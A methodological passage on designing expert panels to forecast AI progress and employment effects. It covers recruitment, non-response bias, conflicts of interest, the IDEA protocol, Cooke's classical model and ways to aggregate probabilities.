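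The panel also produces more explanation than anyone is likely to read. Its members wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys, which would take about 113 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Planners will see only a summary, so they depend on the institute to choose fairly which arguments to include. Publishing all the anonymous explanations would let others check that choice.

Panel members will also leave. If a panel lost 2% of its original members every month, fewer than half would remain after three years, and those who stayed might be the ones most interested in AI. Replacing them keeps the panel large but means that earlier and later forecasts come from different people, so the organiser should report the long-standing members' forecasts separately. People who answer monthly questions about AI may also follow the subject more closely than their colleagues do. That could improve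 their forecasts, but it would make the members less typical of their profession.

How often to consult experts depends on the decision the forecast will inform. The National Research Council considers Delphi well suited to continuous forecasting, because it is fairly cheap and an organiser can repeat it at fixed intervals or when the evidence changes. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. They suggest agreeing on triggers in advance, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. A ministry planning for 2040 could question a small panel once a year and call an extra round if one of these triggers occurs.

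### Who pays and who chooses the questions

An organiser can influence a forecast through the choice of questions and respondents, without changing any answers. Gordon and Helmer used their own judgement to choose 17 of the 39 unsettled inventions for further questions. Of their 82 respondents, 35 worked at RAND and seven more were its consultants. RAND did much of its work for the Air Force, and one of the panels was about future weapons. There is no sign that these ties distorted the results, but colleagues may share assumptions that four rounds of anonymous questions won't reveal.

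The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the MIT and Queensland study and reviewed its design. According to the report, the bank had no influence on the collection, analysis or interpretation of the data. IDM reports that two of the bank's employees were also on the panel. Two people out of 272 can't have changed the results much, and the panel's view that finance is among the sectors most vulnerable to AI is plausible. The bank's review of the design matters more, because the choice of harms and sectors on the form limits what the experts can say. The organisers disclosed the arrangement, but it would have been better to also publish what the bank asked them to change.

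Shared funding is harder to notice. Open Philanthropy has given money to AI Impacts, Metaculus, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute, and has long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. These four organisations' forecasts differ a good deal, so the funder evidently doesn't dictate the answers, but it may affect which questions get asked. If most of the money comes from people who worry about catastrophe, there may be many forecasts of AGI and extinction and few of how hospitals will use AI. A government that needs the second kind will probably have to pay for it.

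To keep forecasting independent of the AI companies, Sarma and colleagues propose that universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships should all be able to test influential forecasts, so that the work doesn't depend on one institution. The testers would challenge the main assumptions, check how much the result changes when an assumption changes, and compare old predictions with what happened. This seems right, although RAND isn't neutral either, because the review names it among the organisations that already evaluate AI systems and recommends that governments and philanthropists pay for more of this work.

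Independence can also conflict with usefulness. The National Research Council advises organisers to involve the decision maker in the forecast, so that she understands its assumptions and feels some ownership of the result. But a minister who has already promised to train fewer radiologists may prefer questions that make advanced AI look imminent. A sensible division is for the ministry to name the decisions it faces and for an outside organiser to choose the panel, word the questions and publish them before any answers arrive.

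The same caution applies to whoever settles the questions later. In the earlier example, the national college of radiologists would test each year whether an AI system reads scans as well as its members. The college has the necessary skill, but its members' jobs depend on the result. The college could supply the scans and the correct diagnoses, and a national statistics office could score the test.

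## Choosing and recruiting the panel

Before looking for panellists, an organiser should work out what the panel needs to know. Suppose a labour ministry asks what percentage of people aged 25 to 54 will be in paid work in 2045. The answer depends on what AI will be able to do, how fast employers will adopt it, what other work people will find and how governments will respond. No profession studies all of these, so the panel needs members from several.

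### Where to find the names

AI Impacts uses publication records to choose whom to survey. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues listed people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 92% of the roughly 21,800 people on the list. Anyone can check who was eligible under this rule, and the organiser can't favour people whose opinions she already knows. Asking experts to recommend other experts is easier, but they may recommend people who agree with them.

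However, a published paper is a lenient requirement that admits students who helped with one experiment as well as heads of laboratories. Critics doubt that so many people can all be experts. Grace and colleagues partly agree, since they call their respondents experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The survey is therefore good evidence of what the profession expects, but weaker evidence of what will happen.

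The list also misses people who don't publish. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the 2024 round probably under-represents staff of the companies that build the most capable systems, because these companies publish less and less at the venues it recruits from. Including them might change the overall result less than expected. Suppose they should make up 10% of the sample, none of them answered, and all of them would have given earlier dates than the current median. The corrected median would then be the 44th percentile of the existing answers, because 10% plus 44% of the other 90% is about half. A planner who wants to know what these people think has to recruit them and analyze their answers as a separate group.

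Adding more conferences makes even less difference. AI Impacts recruited from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. In the 2023 survey, people who had published at the original two and people who had published only at the new ones gave dates for HLMI that were just three months apart.

The type of list used for recruitment can matter more. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, asking when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

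| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All four together | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

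The combined date from the 170 experts, 2040, is the same as the date from the AGI conferences. Participants in those conferences received 20% of the invitations but supplied 42% of the answers, probably because the subject interested them more. Counting each group equally, by averaging the four medians, would give 2047, seven years later. Readers who see only the combined date can't tell how much it depends on who was keen to reply.

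### How many people to invite

If the people who answer are a random sample of a profession, the profession's true median will lie, with about 95% confidence, between two percentiles of their answers. With *n* answers, these percentiles are roughly

50 ± 98/√*n*.

The median of 25 randomly chosen experts' answers will usually fall between about the 30th and 70th percentiles of the whole group's answers. With 100 experts the range narrows to the 40th to 60th percentiles, and with 1,580 to the 47.5th to 52.5th. Halving the range takes four times as many people. The more the experts disagree, the further apart the answers at those percentiles are. Sarma and colleagues mention a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Twenty-five people from such a group would give only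 a very rough idea of its median.

The organiser can find how many invitations to send by dividing the number of answers she needs by the response rate she expects. At 10%, she needs to send a thousand invitations to get a hundred answers. She should also allow for errors in the list. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, but removed nearly a quarter of them because they came from people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 to analyse. Checking a hundred names by hand before sending the invitations would probably have revealed the problem.

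### People who don't answer

The formula for the median assumes that those who answer are typical. If they aren't, the survey has non-response bias, and inviting more people doesn't reduce it. Suppose a share *r* of those invited answer, and their average date differs by *d* years from the average that the others would have given. The survey's average is then wrong by

(1 − *r*) × *d*.

If 10% of the people invited answer, and their dates are on average ten years earlier than everyone else's would be, the survey's average is nine years too early. Doubling the response rate to 20% still leaves an error of eight years. It therefore matters more that the people who answer resemble those who don't than that the response rate is slightly higher.

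For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues first offered $50 to one random group of researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money responded much more often, so the team offered everyone $50 for the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part. Fifteen percent of the people with working addresses answered.

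They then looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps matter only if the missing people would have answered differently. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they made up about 39% of those whose region was known. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise their share to about 46% and move the average date less than a year earlier. But organisers usually can't correct for differences in opinion about AI, because they can't look up what non-respondents think.

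Critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to answer, which would make the survey's estimates of the danger too high. One reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* is that 95% of the people who began the 2023 survey finished it. Even if the 5% who left were the least worried, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster would still be 5%. This reply doesn't address the 85% of invited researchers who never started the survey.

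A better reply is that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have joined because they cared about the subject. A table in the 2023 paper seems less reassuring, since it shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But in the whole survey only 38% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. All three figures can be right only if almost nobody who had thought a moderate amount gave that answer, so the table probably contains a mistake.

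Asking people why they refused doesn't help much either. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain, and only about a dozen did. Two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as attention shifting from present problems to long-term risks. A dozen answers are too few to estimate how common this motive is.

Cian O'Donovan and co-workers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, but only 4% of those they contacted replied. AI Impacts also complains that they didn't explain how they chose whom to contact, reported no attempt to measure non-response bias and apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is defending its own survey, and in 2024 it dropped an even larger share of its responses, though for a good reason. The low response rate matters less than it seems. If the average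 forecasts of respondents and non-respondents differ by ten years, the error is 9.6 years at a 4% response rate and 8.5 years at 15%. The more serious weakness is that nobody compared respondents with non-respondents.

The London survey and AI Impacts used different questions about risk, so the apparent contradiction between their results isn't evidence that either has a biased sample. In the London survey, only 3% of researchers named a threat to human existence when asked an open question about what concerned them most, according to Portfolio. But someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading.

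### Asking the same people again

A panel member's answer may also depend on when she is asked. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and co-workers contacted 2,652 AI researchers, of whom 524 responded, and also resurveyed some people who had answered the AI Impacts survey in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the resurveyed group's date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, so it may be noise.

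In the much larger AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022, although mostly different people answered. This is probably because large surveys average out a lot of individual noise. But a group's date doesn't show how much each person's answer changed, because someone who moves ten years later cancels out someone who moves ten years earlier. To measure individual changes, an organiser can ask some members the same question again a month later, without showing them their first answers. If people's answers often change by ten years when nothing has happened, a ten-year difference between two members is weak evidence that they disagree.

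### How composition moves the result

Forecasts in the AI Impacts data differ most clearly by where respondents studied. In all three surveys up to 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. Nobody knows why, but the gap is a good reason to recruit from several regions, since a panel drawn only from American universities might give a later date than the whole field would.

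Seniority seems to matter less. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on the dates people forecast. But each comparison covered only about 200 people divided into four groups, so a difference of several years could easily have gone undetected. A ministry doesn't have to fill the panel with famous names, but it shouldn't conclude that professors and students agree.

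Forecasts are harder to compare by employer because surveys reach so few of the people who build AI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel expects much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio. But company heads aren't typical of their engineers, and they speak in public while panelists answer anonymously. An organiser who wants to know whether employers affect forecasts has to recruit enough ordinary staff from these companies to make the comparison.

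A loose entry rule may also change the result. Playtech reports that the Cybernews survey of October 2026 accepted anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI, even one that had not been peer reviewed. Of the 103 people who took part, 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for HLMI, but they had answered almost two years earlier and about a more demanding kind of AI, so the entry rule can't explain the whole difference. With 103 answers, the 66% could also be off by nearly ten percentage points through chance alone.

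The best comparison of disciplines is the 2026 experiment by Karger and co-workers described at the beginning, in which economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public disagreed mostly within their own groups. If economists disagree with each other more than they disagree with AI specialists, the organiser's choice of economists matters a great deal. Ten economists recommended by one professor may give a more misleading result than a panel with no economists.

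Readers also need to see each group's results separately. The public made up 72% of the 560 participants in that experiment, so pooling all the answers with equal weight would mainly have shown what the public thought.

### What other professions and the public can add

Economists can say what may happen when a machine takes over part of a job. If AI makes reading a scan much cheaper, hospitals may order more scans, and the number of radiologists may fall by a smaller percentage than the time each scan takes. Economists also know how wages, taxes and retirement ages affect the number of people who work. But they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do, and their estimates are based on machines that replaced a few tasks at a time. Those estimates may be a poor guide if AI takes over most office work within a few years.

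Historians of technology know how long earlier technological changes took. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David describes how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors didn't supply half of the factories' mechanical power until about 1920. To get the full benefit, owners had to redesign their buildings around the new motors. A historian would ask what the equivalent redesign is for AI. But she can't tell whether AI will spread like electricity, and a panel of historians might share a favourite comparison that turns out to be wrong. It helps to ask each of them for one past technology that spread quickly and one that spread slowly, and for the reasons AI might resemble either.

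Sociologists and political scientists study how professions defend their licences, how unions bargain and when voters demand new laws. All three can determine whether a hospital or school may use a system that already works. These researchers often specialise in one country, so a panel on employment in Poland needs people who know Polish institutions. They may also underestimate how cheap and capable a system could become, and therefore how strong the pressure to change the rules will be.

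Members of the public know their own jobs and what they would accept, such as whether they would let AI teach their children. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) compares their beliefs with those of experts. According to Portfolio, the public forecast less progress than the experts in 71% of cases. The median member of the public expected generative AI to assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, while the median expert expected 18%.

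The public's forecasts about the technology itself can be hard to make sense of. In spring 2026, AI could complete software tasks of up to 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey at the time, the public's median forecast was that this would reach three hours by the end of the year, but not eight hours until 2037. Task length would therefore double in about eight months and then take around seven years to double again. Many respondents had probably never thought about how the two answers fit together, although the two medians may come from different people and a slowdown is possible.

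The public can disagree with experts because of differing values, not just ignorance. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio also describes, found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Their answers depend partly on what they count as positive. AI experts know more about the technology, but they have no more right than the public to decide whether cheaper services are worth losing one's job.

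A ministry that consults the public also needs a proper sample. For *A New Age of Enlightenment?*, a study of AI's effects by 2040, Rainie and Anderson (2024) surveyed the public through a polling company's online panel. The company had recruited the panel by choosing telephone numbers and home addresses at random. An open poll on a website would mostly attract people who already have strong views about AI. Rainie and Anderson canvassed experts separately, so readers could compare the two sets of answers.

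### Which interests to declare

Money and reputation can bias a forecast in either direction, so the organiser should ask every member the same questions about them before the first round:

- Who has employed you or paid you for advice in the past three years?
- Do you or your close family own shares or options in a company that develops or sells AI, or in one that it could put out of business?
- Who funds your research?
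- Have you made a public prediction or a bet on this subject?
- Does a confidentiality agreement stop you from using anything you know?
- Could you influence how the question is settled?

People often forget to ask about public predictions. Someone known for predicting AGI in 2028 may find it embarrassing to give a different date, even if she has no money at stake. From the answers about confidentiality, the organiser learns which panellists may be holding something back when they stay silent.

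Excluding everyone with an interest would remove almost all the builders and many of the employers who know how companies use AI. The organiser should exclude only people who could influence how the question is settled. For the others, she can publish each group's median with and without the members who own shares in AI companies. If the two medians are close, the shares probably don't matter much, although colleagues without shares may still hope for a promotion. To protect anonymity, she can publish the interests as totals, such as "nine of the 16 builders own shares in their employer".

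Organisers have interests too. Grace and colleagues name their funders, and AI Impacts responds to the suspicion that it wants to please them by saying that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that it paid much of what it raised for the survey to respondents to make the sample less biased. This is a good answer to the charge that it deliberately distorts results, but it doesn't address the earlier worry about which questions get funded.

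### A panel for employment in 2045

The labour ministry's question about people aged 25 to 54 suits a long-range panel because the national statistics office already publishes the figure every year. The panel below has 116 members. The expected response rates are guesses that the ministry should test with a small first batch of invitations.

| Group | Members | Invitations (expected response) | Why they are there |
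|---|---|---|---|
| Builders, at most four from any company | 16 | 160 (10%) | They know what systems now in development can do and what is holding them back |
| AI researchers outside those companies | 20 | 200 (10%) | They can check the builders' claims and know about other approaches |
| Labour and growth economists | 24 | 120 (20%) | The question is about employment, which they study |
| Historians of technology, sociologists and political scientists | 16 | 80 (20%) | They know how fast earlier technologies spread and what slowed them |
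| Employers, union officials and regulators | 16 | 80 (20%) | They know which jobs could change and who could stop it |
| Superforecasters | 24 | 48 (50%) | They are practised at turning mixed evidence into probabilities |

The economists and superforecasters form the largest groups because the question is about employment in the distant future. The builders form a small group because their main task is to supply an assumption for the employment forecasts. They and the other AI researchers first estimate what share of today's office tasks AI will be able to do by 2030 and by 2035. Everyone sees both groups' estimates and reasons, and then forecasts employment in 2045. The builders make this forecast too, so that the ministry can see whether they differ from the economists.

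For each group, the ministry draws names at random from a published list, such as a list of authors in labour-economics journals or members of employers' associations. If someone refuses, the ministry draws another name from the same list. For builders, the replacement should come from the same company where possible, or the panel will fill up with staff of whichever company lets its employees take part. The organiser records refusals and compares the employers, regions and seniority of the people who refused with those of the panel members.

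The invitation can't be as vague as the one AI Impacts sent, because people won't agree to several hours of work without knowing what it is about. Paying members helps attract people who aren't especially interested in AI. AI Impacts offered $50 for 16 minutes of work, or about $190 an hour. At that rate, three hours of work from all 116 members would cost about $65,000, not counting staff.

The ministry should also survey a random sample of 1,000 adults, mainly about themselves. It can ask whether they would retrain, retire early or accept public services without human staff, and the panel can read their answers before it forecasts. The public can forecast employment too, as long as the ministry always keeps those forecasts separate from the panel's.

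The ministry should publish its reporting rule before the first answer arrives. Under this rule, it reports for each group how many people it invited, how many answered, the median, the quartiles and the declared interests. These appear in the same table as any combined figure, and before it. If fewer than ten members of a group answer, the ministry publishes their reasons but not their median, which would be mostly noise and might reveal who said what.

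The ministry should report that two groups disagree only if the ranges for their medians don't overlap. For a group with 24 answers, the range runs from about the 30th to the 70th percentile of its answers, and for a group with 16, from about the 25th to the 75th. Suppose the economists' range is 74% to 81% in paid work and the builders' is 45% to 68%. The ministry would report a disagreement and compare the two groups' forecasts of what AI will be able to do. If those are similar, the groups disagree about the labour market, and the economists' answer deserves more weight.

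## Asking for the numbers, combining them and reporting the result

The labour ministry now has a panel of 116 people and a question about employment in 2045. It still has to decide how to ask for numbers, how to combine them and what to tell the minister. If it asks only for a best guess and a margin of error, many experts will give ranges that are much too narrow. The averaging formula also matters, because two standard formulas can give 31% and 19% for the same three probabilities.

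### The IDEA protocol, step by step

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and it works best with groups of about ten experts. It resembles a Delphi study, but the experts also discuss the question with each other. They do not need to agree, because the organiser combines their final answers with a formula.

According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, the protocol aims to reduce anchoring (staying too close to the first number that comes to mind), overconfidence, and deference to dominant members. The table shows how the ministry could run the protocol, with a practice round added.

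| Step | What the expert does | Error it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Reads the definition of "in paid work" and asks about unclear cases | Answering a different question |
| Practice | Gives ranges for ten figures the ministry already knows, then sees how many ranges contained the truth | Overconfidence |
| First estimate | Looks up evidence, then gives the lowest plausible figure, the highest, a best guess and her confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds | Anchoring, overconfidence |
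| Reasons | Writes down why, and what could prove her wrong | Overconfidence |
| Discussion | Sees a chart of the group's anonymous answers and questions the reasons behind them | Misunderstandings, missing evidence |
| Revision | Answers again in private | Deference |
| Aggregation | Nothing; the organiser applies a formula chosen beforehand | Deference |

The order of the numbers in the first estimate matters. An expert who starts with a best guess of 74% may just add and subtract a few points to get her range. Asking for the lowest plausible figure first makes her think about how employment could collapse before she has a best guess to defend.

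She also chooses her own confidence level, and the organiser then stretches or shrinks everyone's range to the same level. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, cite an earlier experiment in which this made people less overconfident. If *L* is the low figure, *U* the high one, *B* the best guess, *C* the expert's confidence and *S* the level the organiser wants, the new bounds are

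*B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C* and *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

Suppose she gives a range of 60% to 80%, with a best guess of 74%, and is 60% confident in the range. To turn it into an 80% range, the organiser multiplies both distances from the best guess by 80/60, which gives about 55% to 82%. The formula is crude and can produce an employment rate above 100%, so she sees the new range before the discussion and can correct it in her second answer.

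### Evidence from the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming and her co-workers tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on one reef. They divided 76 people at random into eight groups and ran the exercise in five weeks using email, PDF forms and one conference call. Fifty-eight completed both rounds. The team could score only 13 of the questions because, during the study, an agency changed how it counted stranded turtles.

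On an error scale where 0 is perfect and 0.31 is the worst possible score on a question, the median person scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group average scored 0.032. After the discussion, the median group scored 0.027. About two-thirds of the total improvement therefore came from averaging, which the organiser can do without discussion.

Discussion still helped most participants who changed any of their best guesses, making 36 of the 44 more accurate overall. One participant predicted 60 starfish per two-minute tow, then corrected this to 0.6 after seeing the group's answers. The true figure was 0.14. Uncorrected, that error alone would have added almost six to the average of a group of ten.

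The evidence that discussion reduces overconfidence is weaker. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards, but that is a difference of one question out of 13. The study also had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from thinking twice. All the answers were known within about seven months, so the study doesn't show that discussion improves forecasts for 2045.

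Hemming and colleagues also found that combining the answers of all 58 people gave no better results than the separate groups of five to nine, and that people's experience and ratings of their own knowledge didn't predict their accuracy. Since about a quarter of the participants dropped out, they recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people per group. The ministry could divide its panel into ten mixed groups, each with one or two builders, two or three economists and so on. A smaller panel would be enough for a good average, but the ministry needs 116 people to compare professions.

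Written reasons help other members find mistakes and may show who has thought carefully. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, analysed 25 people's forecasts of whether 25 scientific findings would replicate. People who gave a larger number of distinct reasons were more accurate on average, but giving their forecasts more weight didn't improve the group average much.

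The best evidence for practice questions comes from the Good Judgment Project, which gave a random group of forecasters about an hour's training in probability. Over the following year, they scored roughly 10% better than untrained forecasters. That is a large improvement for an hour's training, though again on short-range questions.

### Cooke's classical model

IDEA normally gives every expert's answer the same weight. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method he called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say its central idea is to treat each expert as a statistical hypothesis, which the seed questions can test.

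Each expert answers the organiser's main questions and about ten seed questions from her own field. For each question she gives three figures, and she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The figures divide the possible answers into four ranges. If she is well calibrated, the truth will fall into these ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

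The calibration score measures how far the actual shares are from these. Call the actual shares *s*₁ to *s*₄ and the expected shares *p*₁ to *p*₄. The relative information between them is

*I* = Σ *sᵢ* × ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*),

which is zero when the shares match and grows as they move apart. With *N* seed questions, the organiser calculates 2*N* × *I* and looks up how often a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least that large. The answer is the expert's calibration score. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly or worse through bad luck.

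Suppose the truth falls below an expert's range on three of ten questions and above it on another three. On the other four, it falls below her middle figure twice and above it twice, so her counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Then *I* is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or 0.75, and 2*N* × *I* is 15.0. Only about one well-calibrated expert in 500 would do this badly, so her score is near 0.002. The table compares her with four others.

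| Truths in the four bins | 2*N* × *I* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The third expert's ranges always contained the truth, and he scores slightly worse than the first because his ranges may be too wide. The fourth expert's 90% ranges missed four times out of ten, but a statistician using the common 0.05 cutoff still couldn't reject the hypothesis that she is well calibrated. With only ten questions, a statistician can detect only severe overconfidence, and the chi-square approximation is rough.

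An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score. The organiser first sets a background range a little wider than all the experts' answers. If *rᵢ* is the share of this range that lies in each of an expert's four bins, her information score for the question is

Σ *pᵢ* × ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*).

With a background range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores only 0.04, because his answer barely narrows the range. The organiser averages this score over the questions.

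An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff. The organiser rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose the overconfident expert in the last row has an information score of 1.15, and the expert in the second row has 0.5. The products of their scores are about 0.002 and 0.34, so even without a cutoff the second expert gets more than 99% of the weight. Narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration, because calibration scores differ by factors of hundreds, much more than information scores usually do.

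The model is designed to keep the calibration and informativeness scores separate. According to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, the model's users dislike the Brier score because it mixes the two. An overconfident forecaster can get the same Brier score as someone who always says 50%, although the organiser might want to retrain the overconfident forecaster and drop the other.

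### Does weighting by performance work?

Analysts have used the model for volcanic eruptions, food poisoning and nuclear safety, among other subjects. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) reviewed 33 applications from 2006 to 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the 320 experts were statistically accurate, with 227 having a calibration score below 0.05. If all the experts had been well calibrated, about 16 would have scored so low by chance. But in 25 of the 33 studies at least one expert did acceptably well, so the organiser had someone to give the weight to.

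Colson and Cooke also found that the weighted combinations were better calibrated and more informative than equally weighted ones. This comparison is biased towards weighting if it uses the same questions to set the weights and to test them. A fairer test uses some seed questions to calculate the weights and the others to score the result. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to use eight for the weights and two for the test. In tests of this kind, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. A result at least that strong would occur about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

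Others have been less impressed. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, discusses several earlier attempts to test the model in this way. The decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke rightly objected that this method makes the weights look worse than they are, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight, and the group is then scored on that question. But most of the favourable evidence comes from people who use the model professionally, and a test by outsiders on new questions would be more convincing.

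The model is also hard work for the organiser, and Hanea and Nane call it fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. For a study of an oyster parasite, described in *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, two international specialists helped to write 15 seed questions and couldn't join the panel because they knew the answers. In a small field, losing the two people who know it best may harm the result more than the weights can improve it.

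Another objection is that one or two people can end up with nearly all the weight, as in the example above. The ministry would then have recruited 116 people and published a result that reflects little more than one person's opinion. It can reduce this problem by publishing the equally weighted result next to the weighted one. The weights matter only if the two results are far apart, in which case readers should know how few people the weighted result depends on.

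The two methods can be combined. The oyster study used the IDEA protocol with seed questions, and Hemming has since shown how to add Cooke's weights to the protocol's four-number format. The ministry would have to ask for fixed percentiles as well, since one expert's "lowest plausible figure" could be their 5th percentile and another's could be their 1st.

### Can seed questions about 2027 find good judges of 2050?

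An expert who is well calibrated on ten questions about next year might still be badly overconfident about 2050. In an early experiment by Cooke and two co-workers, people's performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict their performance on questions from their own field. Sarma and colleagues doubt that calibration on precise short-range questions carries over to the date of AGI, and they find no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions that had resolved was almost unrelated to people's views on risks by 2100.

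Good seed questions about AI are also hard to write, because benchmark results tend to rise together and the chi-square test assumes independent questions. If all ten results landed above an expert's ranges, her counts would be 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the model would score her below one in a billion for what was really one mistake.

The ministry can reduce this problem by spreading the seeds over different subjects, such as chip exports, new power stations, retirement ages and hospital software. It can also include questions about slow changes in the past whose answers few people know. For instance, it could ask by how many percentage points the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 changed between 1985 and 2005 in ten named countries. These questions test whether an expert understands how much can change in twenty years. Even an expert who does may have drawn the wrong lesson from the past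 if AI changes work much faster than earlier technologies did.

Seeds are less useful when the main question asks for the probability of an event instead of a quantity. Hanea's team explains that an organiser then needs far more of them. Suppose an expert gives ten unlikely events a 5% chance each. If she is right, there is a 60% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance of each is 10%, there is a 35% chance that none does. Ten results can therefore hardly distinguish a good forecaster from one whose estimates are off by a factor of two.

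For a question about 2045, the best use of seed questions is to find experts whose ranges are far too narrow even in the short run. The organiser can ask these experts to reconsider, or give their answers less weight. Short-run scores don't justify choosing one well-calibrated expert's date over another's.

### Combining probabilities

Suppose three experts give AI a 2%, 30% and 60% chance of doing most office work by 2035. The mean is 31% and the median is 30%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, first turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The three odds are 0.020, 0.43 and 1.5. Their product is 0.013, and its cube root is 0.24, which corresponds to a probability of 19%.

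| Rule | 2%, 30% and 60% | 0.1%, 30% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 31% | 30% |
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 19% | 8% |

The second column shows the results if the most sceptical expert says 0.1% instead of 2%. The mean and the median barely change, although his estimate is twenty times lower. The geometric mean falls by more than half, and if he said 0%, it would fall to zero no matter what the others said.

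The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them has the right picture of AI but nobody knows which, each has a one-in-three chance of being right and the mean is the correct answer. The geometric mean makes more sense if an extreme probability reflects strong evidence. But if the sceptic merely typed the smallest number that seemed reasonable, the geometric mean gives him far too much influence. The median protects against slips and exaggeration, but it would still be 30% if the third expert said 99%.

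Hanea and her co-workers compared 21 rules for combining forecasts, using forecasts of scientific replications, and tested some of those rules on two sets of political forecasts. The mean and the median were often among the worst. The rule that most consistently did best was an "extremised" mean, which pushes the average further from 50%. This can help because each expert may be cautious from knowing only part of the evidence, while the group knows more. If five people each say 70% based on different facts, the right answer may be 85%.

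The differences between the rules were small, though, and Hanea and colleagues caution against making much of the ranking. Extremising worked on a set of questions for which the plain average was on the right side of 50% more than 84% of the time. When the average is on the wrong side, extremising makes the error worse. Nobody knows whether the average is on the right side for a question about AI in 2045, so the ministry has little reason to extremise its result.

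Analysts also have to choose how to combine experts' ranges. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, and another is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2060 and 2080. Averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds gives 2045 to 2060, a period in which both consider AGI very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities for each year instead gives two separate peaks, which represents the panel's views accurately. Hemming's team averaged the bounds in the reef study. Averaging bounds is simple and does little harm when the experts' ranges overlap, but it would have produced ranges that failed the calibration test in 18 of the 33 applications of Cooke's model.

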